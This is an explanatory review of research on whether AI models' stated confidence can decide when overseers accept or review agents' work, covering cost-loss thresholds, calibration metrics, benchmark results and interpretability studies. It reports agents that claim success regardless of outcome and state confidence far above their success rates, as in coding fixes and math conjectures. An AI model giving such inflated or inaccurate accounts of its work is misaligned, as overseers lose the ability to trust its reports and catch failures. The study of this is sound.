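# Can a Model's Self-Reported Uncertainty Be Trusted in Oversight Decisions?

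## Stated confidence and the decision to accept or check an AI's work

An AI model's stated confidence is how likely it says its work is to be right, expressed as a probability or a phrase such as "very likely." It matters most when models work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. People cannot check everything that agents produce, so an overseer (a person, or a system that a person has set up) decides which work to accept without review and which to escalate to a human reviewer.

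Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug in a billing service. It edits three files, runs the tests, and reports that it is 98% sure the fix is complete. An engineer's review would cost $20, while a faulty fix that reached customers would cost $1,000 to correct. The overseer has to decide whether to pay for the review or accept the fix without it.

An agent's report that it has completed a task is little help in deciding whether to check its work. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a coding agent working in business software that almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, poor or wrong. The software raised an error for a bad import or a wrong field name, but nothing flagged a breach of company policy, so code that ran was taken for a completed task. A probability can carry more information than "done", but it can also mislead. In *Agentic Uncertainty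 Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report four agents' estimates of the chance that a software fix would succeed, for a fix that failed. The first agent put the chance at 72% before any work began, a second watching the work in progress put it at 78%, a third that read the finished code put it at 92%, and a fourth told to look for bugs still put it at 85%.

### The accept-or-review rule

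Let p be the probability that the work is right, L the loss from accepting a failure and r the cost of a review. Assume for the moment that the reviewer catches every failure. Accepting the work then costs (1 − p)L on average, and reviewing it costs r whatever the outcome. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than r, which rearranges to

p > 1 − r/L.

The right-hand side is the threshold. With r = $20 and L = $1,000, it is 0.98. The billing fix is exactly at the threshold, because a 2% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $20, the same as the cost of the review. On average, accepting the fix without review would save the overseer $10 at 99% and cost $30 more than the review at 95%.

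The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a failure. A failure that costs as much as four reviews gives a threshold of 0.75, one that costs ten reviews gives 0.9, and one that costs a hundred gives 0.99. A stated confidence of 95% may therefore be high enough to accept an agent's change to a help page without review but far too low for a change to payments. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) treats the review decision as an instance of the standard cost-loss model, citing a 1977 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The model also applies to weather, where forecasters use it to decide when a forecast justifies paying to protect something, such as a crop against frost. For language-model agents, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that 1 − r/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided that the probabilities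 used are accurate.

That proviso matters because the p in the formula is the real chance of success, and the overseer has only the number the agent gave. Suppose that, over a long run of tasks, work with a stated confidence of 98% turns out right only 85% of the time. Each acceptance then costs $150 in expected loss, against $20 for a review. Over a thousand such tasks, the overseer loses about $150,000 despite applying the rule correctly, when reviewing everything would have cost $20,000. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show more generally that if every stated probability equals the true one plus a constant bias, the effective threshold falls by the amount of the bias, and expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. With a bias of 13 points, an overseer who applies a threshold of 0.98 is in fact accepting work with a true chance of success as low as 0.85. If the bias is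 negative, the overseer reviews some work that should have been accepted.

When the probabilities are sound, the formula does about as well as a threshold fitted to data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares the two on automated decisions where a wrong action counts as a loss of ten reviews. For one well-calibrated model, the formula's threshold of 0.9 led to a loss of 0.248 reviews per item, against 0.234 for the threshold that minimised loss on half of the data. When an error counted as a hundred reviews, the fitted threshold depended on a handful of errors and could do worse on new data. For another model, it led to a loss of 0.90 reviews per item, against 0.59 for the formula. Fitting a threshold therefore has the least data to draw on when the stakes are high. The formula is also most sensitive to biased probabilities in those cases, because a threshold of 0.99 leaves no room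 for a bias of even two points.

Real reviewers miss things. If a reviewer catches only a share h of failures, a review costs r plus the loss from the failures that slip past, which is (1 − h)(1 − p)L. Setting this against (1 − p)L gives the rule

accept when p > 1 − r/(hL).

In the billing example, if the reviewer catches only half of all failures, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.96, because the same $20 review prevents half as much expected loss. If hL, the share of failures caught times the loss from a failure, is smaller than the review cost r, the threshold falls below zero and review is never worth its cost.

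This version assumes that worse work leaves more errors behind after review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), on software that reads figures from financial documents, assumes that a reviewed figure has the same residual chance of error however doubtful it was beforehand. Review is then worthwhile when p is below 1 − r/L minus that residual error. With a residual error of 1% and the costs above, the threshold is 0.97. The constant rate suits a reviewer who redoes the work, such as a clerk who reads the invoice again, while the share h suits one who inspects someone else's work for faults, as code reviewers mostly do. Neither figure is really constant, since reviewers tire as the queue grows. The loss L can also vary, even within one task. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) points out that a single threshold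 cannot serve for both a wrong "safe" and a wrong "unsafe" if they cause different losses.

Instead of asking for a stated confidence, an overseer could let the agent decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on four kinds of recorded human decision, including loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They gave each model a hint about how accurate its prediction was likely to be, and looked for the hinted accuracy at which it escalated half the time. That point was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which comes from the same developer and generation. Neither model size nor model family predicted this point. Stating the relative costs in the prompt and allowing more reasoning helped. When errors were four times as costly as escalations, these changes raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. It still chose wrongly about one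 time in eight, although a simple calculation gives the right choice. If an overseer instead asks for a probability and applies the threshold outside the model, the people who bear the costs can decide how to weigh them.

### Calibration and discrimination

Stated probabilities can be judged on calibration and discrimination, which are largely independent. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance of success do succeed. Discrimination is the tendency to give higher confidence to correct work than to incorrect work, however high or low the numbers are overall. In an invented example, three agents attempt the same ten tasks, and all three succeed on the same six and fail on the same four.

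| Task | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | success | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | success | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | success | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | failure | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 6 | success | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| 7 | success | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| 8 | failure | 60% | 99% | 40% |
| 9 | failure | 60% | 99% | 40% |
| 10 | failure | 60% | 99% | 40% |

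Agent A is perfectly calibrated, because it gave all ten tasks 60% and six succeeded. But its confidence doesn't discriminate between successes and failures, so it can't help anyone choose which tasks to check. Agent B discriminates perfectly, because it rated every success higher than every failure, but it is very poorly calibrated, because the tasks it rated at 99% all failed. Agent C is calibrated, since four of its five tasks at 80% succeeded and two of its five at 40% did, and it also discriminates somewhat.

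In the billing example, an overseer with a threshold of 98% reviews all ten tasks from agent A and all ten from agent C, at a cost of $200 per agent. The overseer accepts all ten from agent B and loses $4,000. Yet agent B's confidence figures are the most informative of the three. An overseer who knew how they related to its actual results could set the threshold between 99% and 100%, review only the four failures and pay $80. This kind of correction, fitted on past outcomes, is called recalibration. It can fix agent B's figures but not agent A's, which contain no information about individual tasks.

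Agent C starts to save the overseer money when failures cost less. If a failure costs $50, the threshold is 0.6. The overseer accepts the five tasks on which agent C states 80% confidence, loses $50 on the one that fails, and reviews the other five for $100, for a total of $150. Agent A's tasks cost $200 whether the overseer accepts or reviews them all.

### The scores

One standard measure of these properties is overconfidence, which is the average stated confidence minus the success rate, when that difference is positive. For agent B, it is 99.6% minus 60%, or about 40 percentage points.

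Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and success rate across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Zero is perfect. Conventions for grouping the answers vary. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten groups with equal numbers of answers, while Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used ten confidence ranges of equal width. When Kim and Kang tried other estimators, their comparisons between confidence signals changed by at most 0.027, so the choice of grouping seldom changes a conclusion, though it can obscure small differences between papers.

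AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A correction that changes the confidence scores but keeps their order doesn't affect AUROC.

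The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. A 90% on a success adds 0.01 before averaging, and a 90% on a failure adds 0.81. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, which is why developers can also use it as a reward in training. Grouping the answers by stated confidence splits the score into three parts:

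Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the weighted average, over the groups, of the squared gap between stated confidence and success rate. Despite its name, it is a penalty, so zero is best. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate. It is large when stated confidence sorts tasks into groups with widely different success rates. Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate. It depends only on the tasks and is highest when half of them succeed.

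| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.396 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.392 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.240 | 0.040 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.392 | 0.200 |

No single score is safe to rely on alone. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, note that a system that guesses at random between two answers and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. Agent A's pattern also occurs in practice. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 solve school mathematics problems step by step. It got 93.6% of them right and reported 100% confidence on every one. Its ECE was excellent, at 0.064, but its confidence was useless for finding the 6.4% of answers that were wrong. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation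 and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared 80 models and likewise found that a well-calibrated model does not necessarily rank its right answers above its wrong ones.

Kaddour and colleagues tested coding agents on 100 difficult software tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of them, but agents built on the same model that reviewed the finished code estimated an average 73% probability of success. These estimates had an ECE of 0.42, an AUROC of 0.58 and a Brier score of 0.40. Predicting 35% for every task, without seeing any code, would have given a Brier score of about 0.23. Recalibration reduced the ECE to 0.01 but could not change the AUROC, so the estimates were still only slightly better than chance for choosing which fixes to review.

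### Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement

A researcher can also obtain a confidence score from a model without asking it for one. A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The researcher can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into one score, commonly by taking their geometric mean so that long answers do not score lower just because of their length. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.71.

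Such a score measures how expected the wording was, not whether the claim is true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, observe that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even if the model is sure of the claim. A false sentence can also score high, as in Xiong and colleagues' example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where each word follows naturally from the last.

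Token scores also depend heavily on the context in which the researcher measures them. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it, across five open models and four question sets. The average AUROC of the token score was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, so the choice of context determined which signal looked better. This choice probably explains part of the result in some older comparisons of the two signals.

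An overseer can estimate confidence without access to the model's internals by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and taking the share of answers that match. Xiong and colleagues found that five samples from GPT-3.5 raised the average AUROC over five datasets from 56.4%, for a single stated confidence, to 73.0%. On school mathematics it rose from 54.8% to 92.7%. Running the model five times adds little time for a quiz question, but a lot for the coding tasks of Kaddour and colleagues, where one run could take a quarter of an hour. Matching is also harder for code than for short answers, because two correct fixes for the same bug may share hardly a line.

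Overseers who use a closed model through its developer's API often cannot get token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what the main developers offered for models released up to March 2026. Anthropic had never supplied token probabilities for Claude. Google supplied them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. OpenAI supplied them for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not for o1 or GPT-5. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it supplied them only in some configurations, limited to the five most likely tokens at each position, down from twenty. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support the feature. Estimating uncertainty from repeated runs is too expensive for long tasks, so the model's stated confidence is often the only measure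 available.

An agent can state its confidence in the outcome of a whole task, including all its edits and test runs, but no token in the output represents that outcome, so token probabilities don't measure it directly. Some evidence also suggests that stated confidence draws on more than token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity just after it finished an answer accounted for a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that no combination of token-probability summaries could explain. Hsiao, who used models to grade texts, found that on newer GPT models stated confidence held up better than a token-based score as the grading became more subjective, which reverses the advice based on older models.

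### Where the question comes from

People were trying to get usable probabilities from those who know more than they do long before language models existed. Risk analysts have to estimate the chance of rare events, such as a reactor accident or a volcanic eruption, for which data are always scarce. According to *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, quantifying expert uncertainty has been a cornerstone of their field for over 50 years. This practice is called expert elicitation, and *We're only in it for the knowledge?* counts the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires in successive rounds, among its first formal versions. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes how decision-makers began to take subjective probabilities seriously in the 1960s and 1970s, just as psychologists were showing how badly people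 estimate them. In some studies, people gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the true value, but as few as 65% of the ranges did. The field responded with protocols that fix how questions are asked and how several experts' answers are combined. The Cooke protocol, for example, gives experts seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows, and weights each expert by performance on them.

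In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers, in numbers or words, and found it moderately calibrated even on kinds of problem absent from its training. The same year, Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, showed that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They then had models judge their own proposed answers, and measured the probability the models gave to the word "True". They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. These predictions worked on familiar kinds of question but were poorly calibrated on new ones. Both measures come from inside the model. In 2023, Tian and colleagues instead asked chat models, which had been further trained on human feedback, to state their confidence. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.024, against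 0.078 for probabilities estimated from repeated samples. Within weeks, Xiong and colleagues reported much less encouraging results. Stated values fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and GPT-4's average AUROC over eight datasets was 62.7%. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Tian and colleagues mostly asked for facts and emphasised calibration, while Xiong and colleagues included arithmetic, law and logic puzzles and paid close attention to discrimination. Tian and colleagues also found GPT-4 badly calibrated on questions built around popular misconceptions, with an ECE of 0.35 when it gave a single guess.

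## How well stated confidence matches success, and where the number comes from

### The human record

The classic finding on human calibration is the hard-easy effect. People are overconfident on average, more so on harder questions, and tend to be underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a 1977 paper by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff.

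Suppose someone states 75% confidence on every question of two quizzes, and gets 60% right on the hard one and 90% on the easy one. That person is 15 points overconfident on the hard quiz and 15 points underconfident on the easy one. In practice, people lower their confidence on harder questions, but by less than their accuracy falls. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. Wishful thinking may add to the effect but isn't needed to produce it, so a machine with no motives could show it too.

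Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters have the advantage of judging the same kind of event every day and learning the outcome almost at once. A coding agent's tasks usually vary, and if a fix fails a month later, the model that stated the confidence seldom receives that feedback.

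Michael and colleagues looked for the hard-easy effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using a preregistered analysis plan. Across the question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On school science and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

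Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built one in which only difficulty varies. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. American life tables give the true probability. On average, the models were overconfident at the one-year margin, stating 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%, and underconfident at the 20-year margin, stating 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%.

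The five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this test. Their average ECE was 0.037, against 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. In an extreme case, Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence hardly changed as questions got harder, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty. However, the test is favorable to the models because the margin of error appears in the question and they may have seen the life tables in training. An agent judging its own code has no such clue to how hard the task was.

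### Tests on newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. A quarter of the questions describe physical scenes, a quarter are calculations in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer, and a quarter ask for exact words from well-known books. The rest concern facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Picking answers at random and always stating 25% would give 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

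One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The comparison favors the models, because a Brier score is easier to keep low when most answers are right. Gemini got 82.7% right and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated that success rate as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying confidence by question therefore cut the volunteer's score by half and Gemini's by a little over a quarter. A single volunteer can't represent people in general, but the result gives little support to the idea that the best models already judge their own answers as well as a careful person does.

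Larger models scored better than smaller ones from the same family and generation. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Newer models were not always better, as Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation. On the unknowable questions, the best models stated about 25% confidence but guessed right slightly more often than that. Refusals were scored as a random guess at 25%, so several OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models avoided the penalty for being confidently wrong on some of the book questions by refusing to answer, mostly on copyright grounds.

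Multiple-choice quizzes are very different from agents' usual work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave flagship models from six companies 41 questions about an invented archive of financial documents. The models had to search the files with ordinary programming tools and combine two to five linked facts. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant files and three times with the whole archive.

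When given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers, even though its accuracy fell from 100% on questions with two linked facts to 66.7% on those with five. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of its answers were right. Fable 5, from Anthropic, used more of the scale but was well calibrated only when it stated 90% or more. On those answers, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. On the 20 answers where it stated between 80% and 89%, it was right only 65% of the time.

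Sánchez also gave most of the models a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it got 97.1% right. It would have seemed almost perfectly calibrated if tested only on charts, but its stated confidence stayed at 98% on harder questions. Fable 5 got the same share of the chart questions right, with an average stated confidence of only 89.3%.

The document results depend on an automatic grader that checks whether the answer contains the expected text. A later audit found that it sometimes rejected correct answers because they used a different date format or abbreviated a number. Accepting those variants changed 46 of nearly 1,500 verdicts, all from wrong to right. The share of wrong answers stated with at least 80% confidence fell from 72% under the original grader to about 50% under a provisional regrading. GPT-5.6-sol's 16-point gap between stated confidence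 and accuracy is probably somewhat too large, though closing it would take 19 changed verdicts on that run.

The largest gap between stated confidence and success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved spaces through differential equations, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. The model stated a probability for each on August 12, 2026, and copies of it then worked on the problems until September 1. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or not clearly stated, which left 87. The stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine.

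| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

Solving nine of 87 open conjectures in three weeks is impressive, but the model's stated probabilities were very poor. Their Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating the overall success rate of 10.3% for every problem would have given a better score of 0.093. The probabilities were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). The ratings could therefore help a mathematician with a limited budget choose which problems to try first, but a high rating did not mean that success was likely. With only nine successes, the AUROC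 has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true value could be much closer to chance or a good deal better.

When the model failed, it had often treated a plausible reduction of the problem as a proof. It reduced the conjecture it had rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. Some of the overconfidence also comes from how the model picked the problems. When cases are selected by a noisy estimate, many of those chosen have estimates that are too high. An overseer who accepts only work above a confidence threshold selects the same way, so accepted work is likely to fall short of its stated confidence by more than the average task does.

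*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem in data analysis. Agents running GPT-5.2-Codex answered yes-or-no research questions about 11 published datasets, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. They answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). The researchers ran each analysis 100 times with small changes that should make no difference, such as extra irrelevant columns. They then repeated this after shuffling every column, which destroys any relationship in the data. For each analysis, a supervising agent read the code and the answer and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer.

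If those estimates had been accurate, they would have tracked the share of actual runs that came out more positive, but the rank correlation between the two was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. The estimates mostly stayed between 30 and 70, so their main problem was that they carried little information, rather than that they were too high. Agreement between runs doesn't show that a conclusion is correct, since an agent can repeat the same mistake. But someone who receives a single report still needs to know whether the next run would have contradicted it. A single report could have misled them here, because at least one run supported a "yes" on each of the 11 datasets, although six of the datasets failed at least one of the researchers' two checks on whether a "yes" was justified.

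Models can also reason well about a subject without being able to predict outcomes in it. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on scientific advances that came after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the technical route behind an advance from a list of options 79.2% of the time. Asked whether an advance would happen at all, it was right 49.1% of the time, and the other five models were also near chance. Wu and colleagues also report substantial overconfidence. A fluent, well-informed explanation is therefore weak evidence that the probability given with it is reliable.

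The table below compares the agent and research results. It includes the coding agents of Kaddour and colleagues, which reviewed finished fixes. For Fable 5 on the full archive, it leaves out four answers that had no stated confidence.

| Model | Task | Average stated | Success rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | charts | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
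| Fable 5 | documents, relevant files only | 91.8% | 89.4% | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | documents, relevant files only | 98.5% | 82.9% | +15.6 |
| Fable 5 | documents, full archive | 88.2% | 80.5% | +7.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | documents, full archive | 97.7% | 78.9% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | finished software fixes | 73% | 35% | +38 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 |

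The gap between stated confidence and actual success grows as success gets rarer, from underconfidence on charts to 51 points of overconfidence on conjectures. The rows differ in both model and task, so difficulty alone can't explain the whole trend. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol each attempted three of the tasks, and both show the same trend. The gap also depends on the model. On identical documents, the two models' gaps differ by 11 to 13 points, far more than their accuracy differs on the full archive. No single correction fits a model across all its work, and a gap measured on easy tasks will probably understate the gap on hard ones.

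### Why ranking can survive poor calibration

The life-table test of Michael and colleagues shows how a number can be wrong almost everywhere and still put tasks in the right order. Between the hardest and easiest questions, the true probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by 46. A straight line through those two points is

stated confidence ≈ 29% + 0.56 × true probability.

The line relating stated confidence to true probability crosses perfect calibration at about 66%. Below that the models are overconfident, and above it they are underconfident. Stated confidence still rises with the true probability, so the ranking is preserved. Recalibration would invert the line to estimate the true probability from the stated confidence, turning a stated 40% into about 20%. The conjecture study found a similar pattern, but with stated confidence shifted much further upward.

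Stated confidence can't rank right answers above wrong ones when it is the same for every answer. GPT-5.6-sol put every answer about the relevant files in the 90% to 100% band, so its bands separate right from wrong no better than chance. Fable 5's bands give an AUROC of about 0.72 on the same questions. The ranking can also fail when tasks are all about equally hard, because much of what stated confidence picks up is the difference between easy and hard tasks. That may be partly why the coding agents reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on tasks chosen for their difficulty. The ranking also fails when the model has no information about the outcome, as with the shuffled datasets.

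### When the model forms the number

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at every token each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers who have a model's files can read these activations, or change them partway through a run and see how the output changes. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-5.6-sol or Fable 5. Nearly all the experiments described below used open models with between 3 and 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

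*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tests two accounts of when the number arises. In the first, the model computes its confidence only when the prompt asks for it. In the second, the model computes its confidence as it finishes the answer, stores the result, and retrieves it later. The study's prompts give the question, then the answer, then the request for a confidence level. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so whatever the model has computed at the line break right after the answer cannot depend on the request.

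The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. The researchers first computed the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25, and the same change one token later had no effect. At the last token before the stated confidence, the change worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information travels from the line break to that token.

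The line break could still hold a summary of the answer, from which the model derives its confidence later. To rule this out, the researchers took the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question and put them into a high-confidence run. Stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Swapping activations between two high-confidence questions did not produce this fall, so the transferred activations carried the level of confidence and not just the content of an answer.

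A further test blocked the last token's access to other parts of the text. When the token had no access to the question and answer, the model changed its stated confidence in about 10% of trials, no more than in a control condition. When the token had no access to the line break, the figure was about 21%. This second result appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer one, blocking the direct link had no effect, perhaps because the information reached the last token through the hundred or more tokens in between. These results fit the storage account better than its rival, but the gap between 21% and 10% is small enough that the information may also travel by other routes.

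Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, mostly did too, although disturbing its line break alone had little effect because its written reasoning carried the same information. So when an overseer asks "how sure are you?" straight after an answer, the reply probably reflects a judgement the model has already made, not a fresh check. The main experiments told the model to give its confidence without further reasoning, so they don't show what happens when a model can re-examine its work first.

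In this study, six summaries of the token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Interfering with the activations from which the model produces the first word of its answer did not change its stated confidence. At least in these models, stated confidence seems to reflect some assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

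### Stated confidence and internal confidence

A model's stated confidence reflects only part of the information in its activations. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They compared the probability each model assigned to its chosen option with the confidence it stated when shown its answer afterwards. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, stated confidence was worse than the assigned probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

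For Gemma, the researchers also fitted probes, which are simple formulas that predict some quantity from the activations. Just before the model gave its answer, its activations predicted 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the option probability. Once the activations were in the formula, neither measure helped to predict the other. The two measures seem to reflect the same internal state, each separately and incompletely. The activations predicted which answers were right no better than the option probability did, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.62.

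Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found much more unstated information about correctness in a smaller model of the same family, Gemma 3 4B. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure of how uncertain the model was about the first token of its answer, and 0.619 to 0.837 for probes on its activations, depending on the layer and token. Cacioli concludes that the information exists inside the model but is lost when the model states its confidence.

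The two results are hard to reconcile fully. Cacioli's best probe read the activations at the end of the answer, while Kumaran and colleagues read them before the answer began, and one study used open questions while the other used multiple choice. Cacioli's probes also learned from about 2,000 answers already marked right or wrong, which the model did not have when it stated its confidence. The probes' advantage over stated confidence therefore shows what a developer with activations and marked answers could extract, which is more than the model could be expected to report unaided. Consistent with this, a 2026 paper by Miao and Ungar, which Cacioli cites, found that the signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie at right angles in the activations, so one can change without the other.

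### Whether internal confidence affects what the model does

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models' confidence predicts their behaviour by repeating their questions with a fifth option, which let the model decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. The option probability from the first round was the best predictor of when it would decline, with an effect about ten times that of the question's general difficulty. GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. Stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, although it was less accurate than option probability.

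The causal evidence comes from Gemma alone. Adding a low-confidence direction to its activations made it decline 66.5% of the time, and adding a high-confidence direction reduced this to 7.0%. The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence and a quarter to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. However, they built the direction from cases that differed in how strongly the model preferred its best answer to declining, so adding it would almost certainly affect how often the model declined. In four different models, confidence measured before declining was an option predicted behaviour, which is perhaps the more convincing result.

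Raising Gemma's confidence led it to attempt more questions it didn't know the answers to, so its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The models also didn't apply confidence as instructed. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold, it declined half the time at a threshold of 46%, even when its confidence was 80%. Gemma barely responded to the first wording of this instruction, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a suitable one. Both results support the earlier advice to ask for a probability and apply the threshold outside the model.

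### Which components inflate the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the components that push stated confidence too high. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and ran the rating step again. They focused on cases where the model leaned much more strongly towards high ratings for its own wrong answer than for the correct one, and traced which components accounted for the difference.

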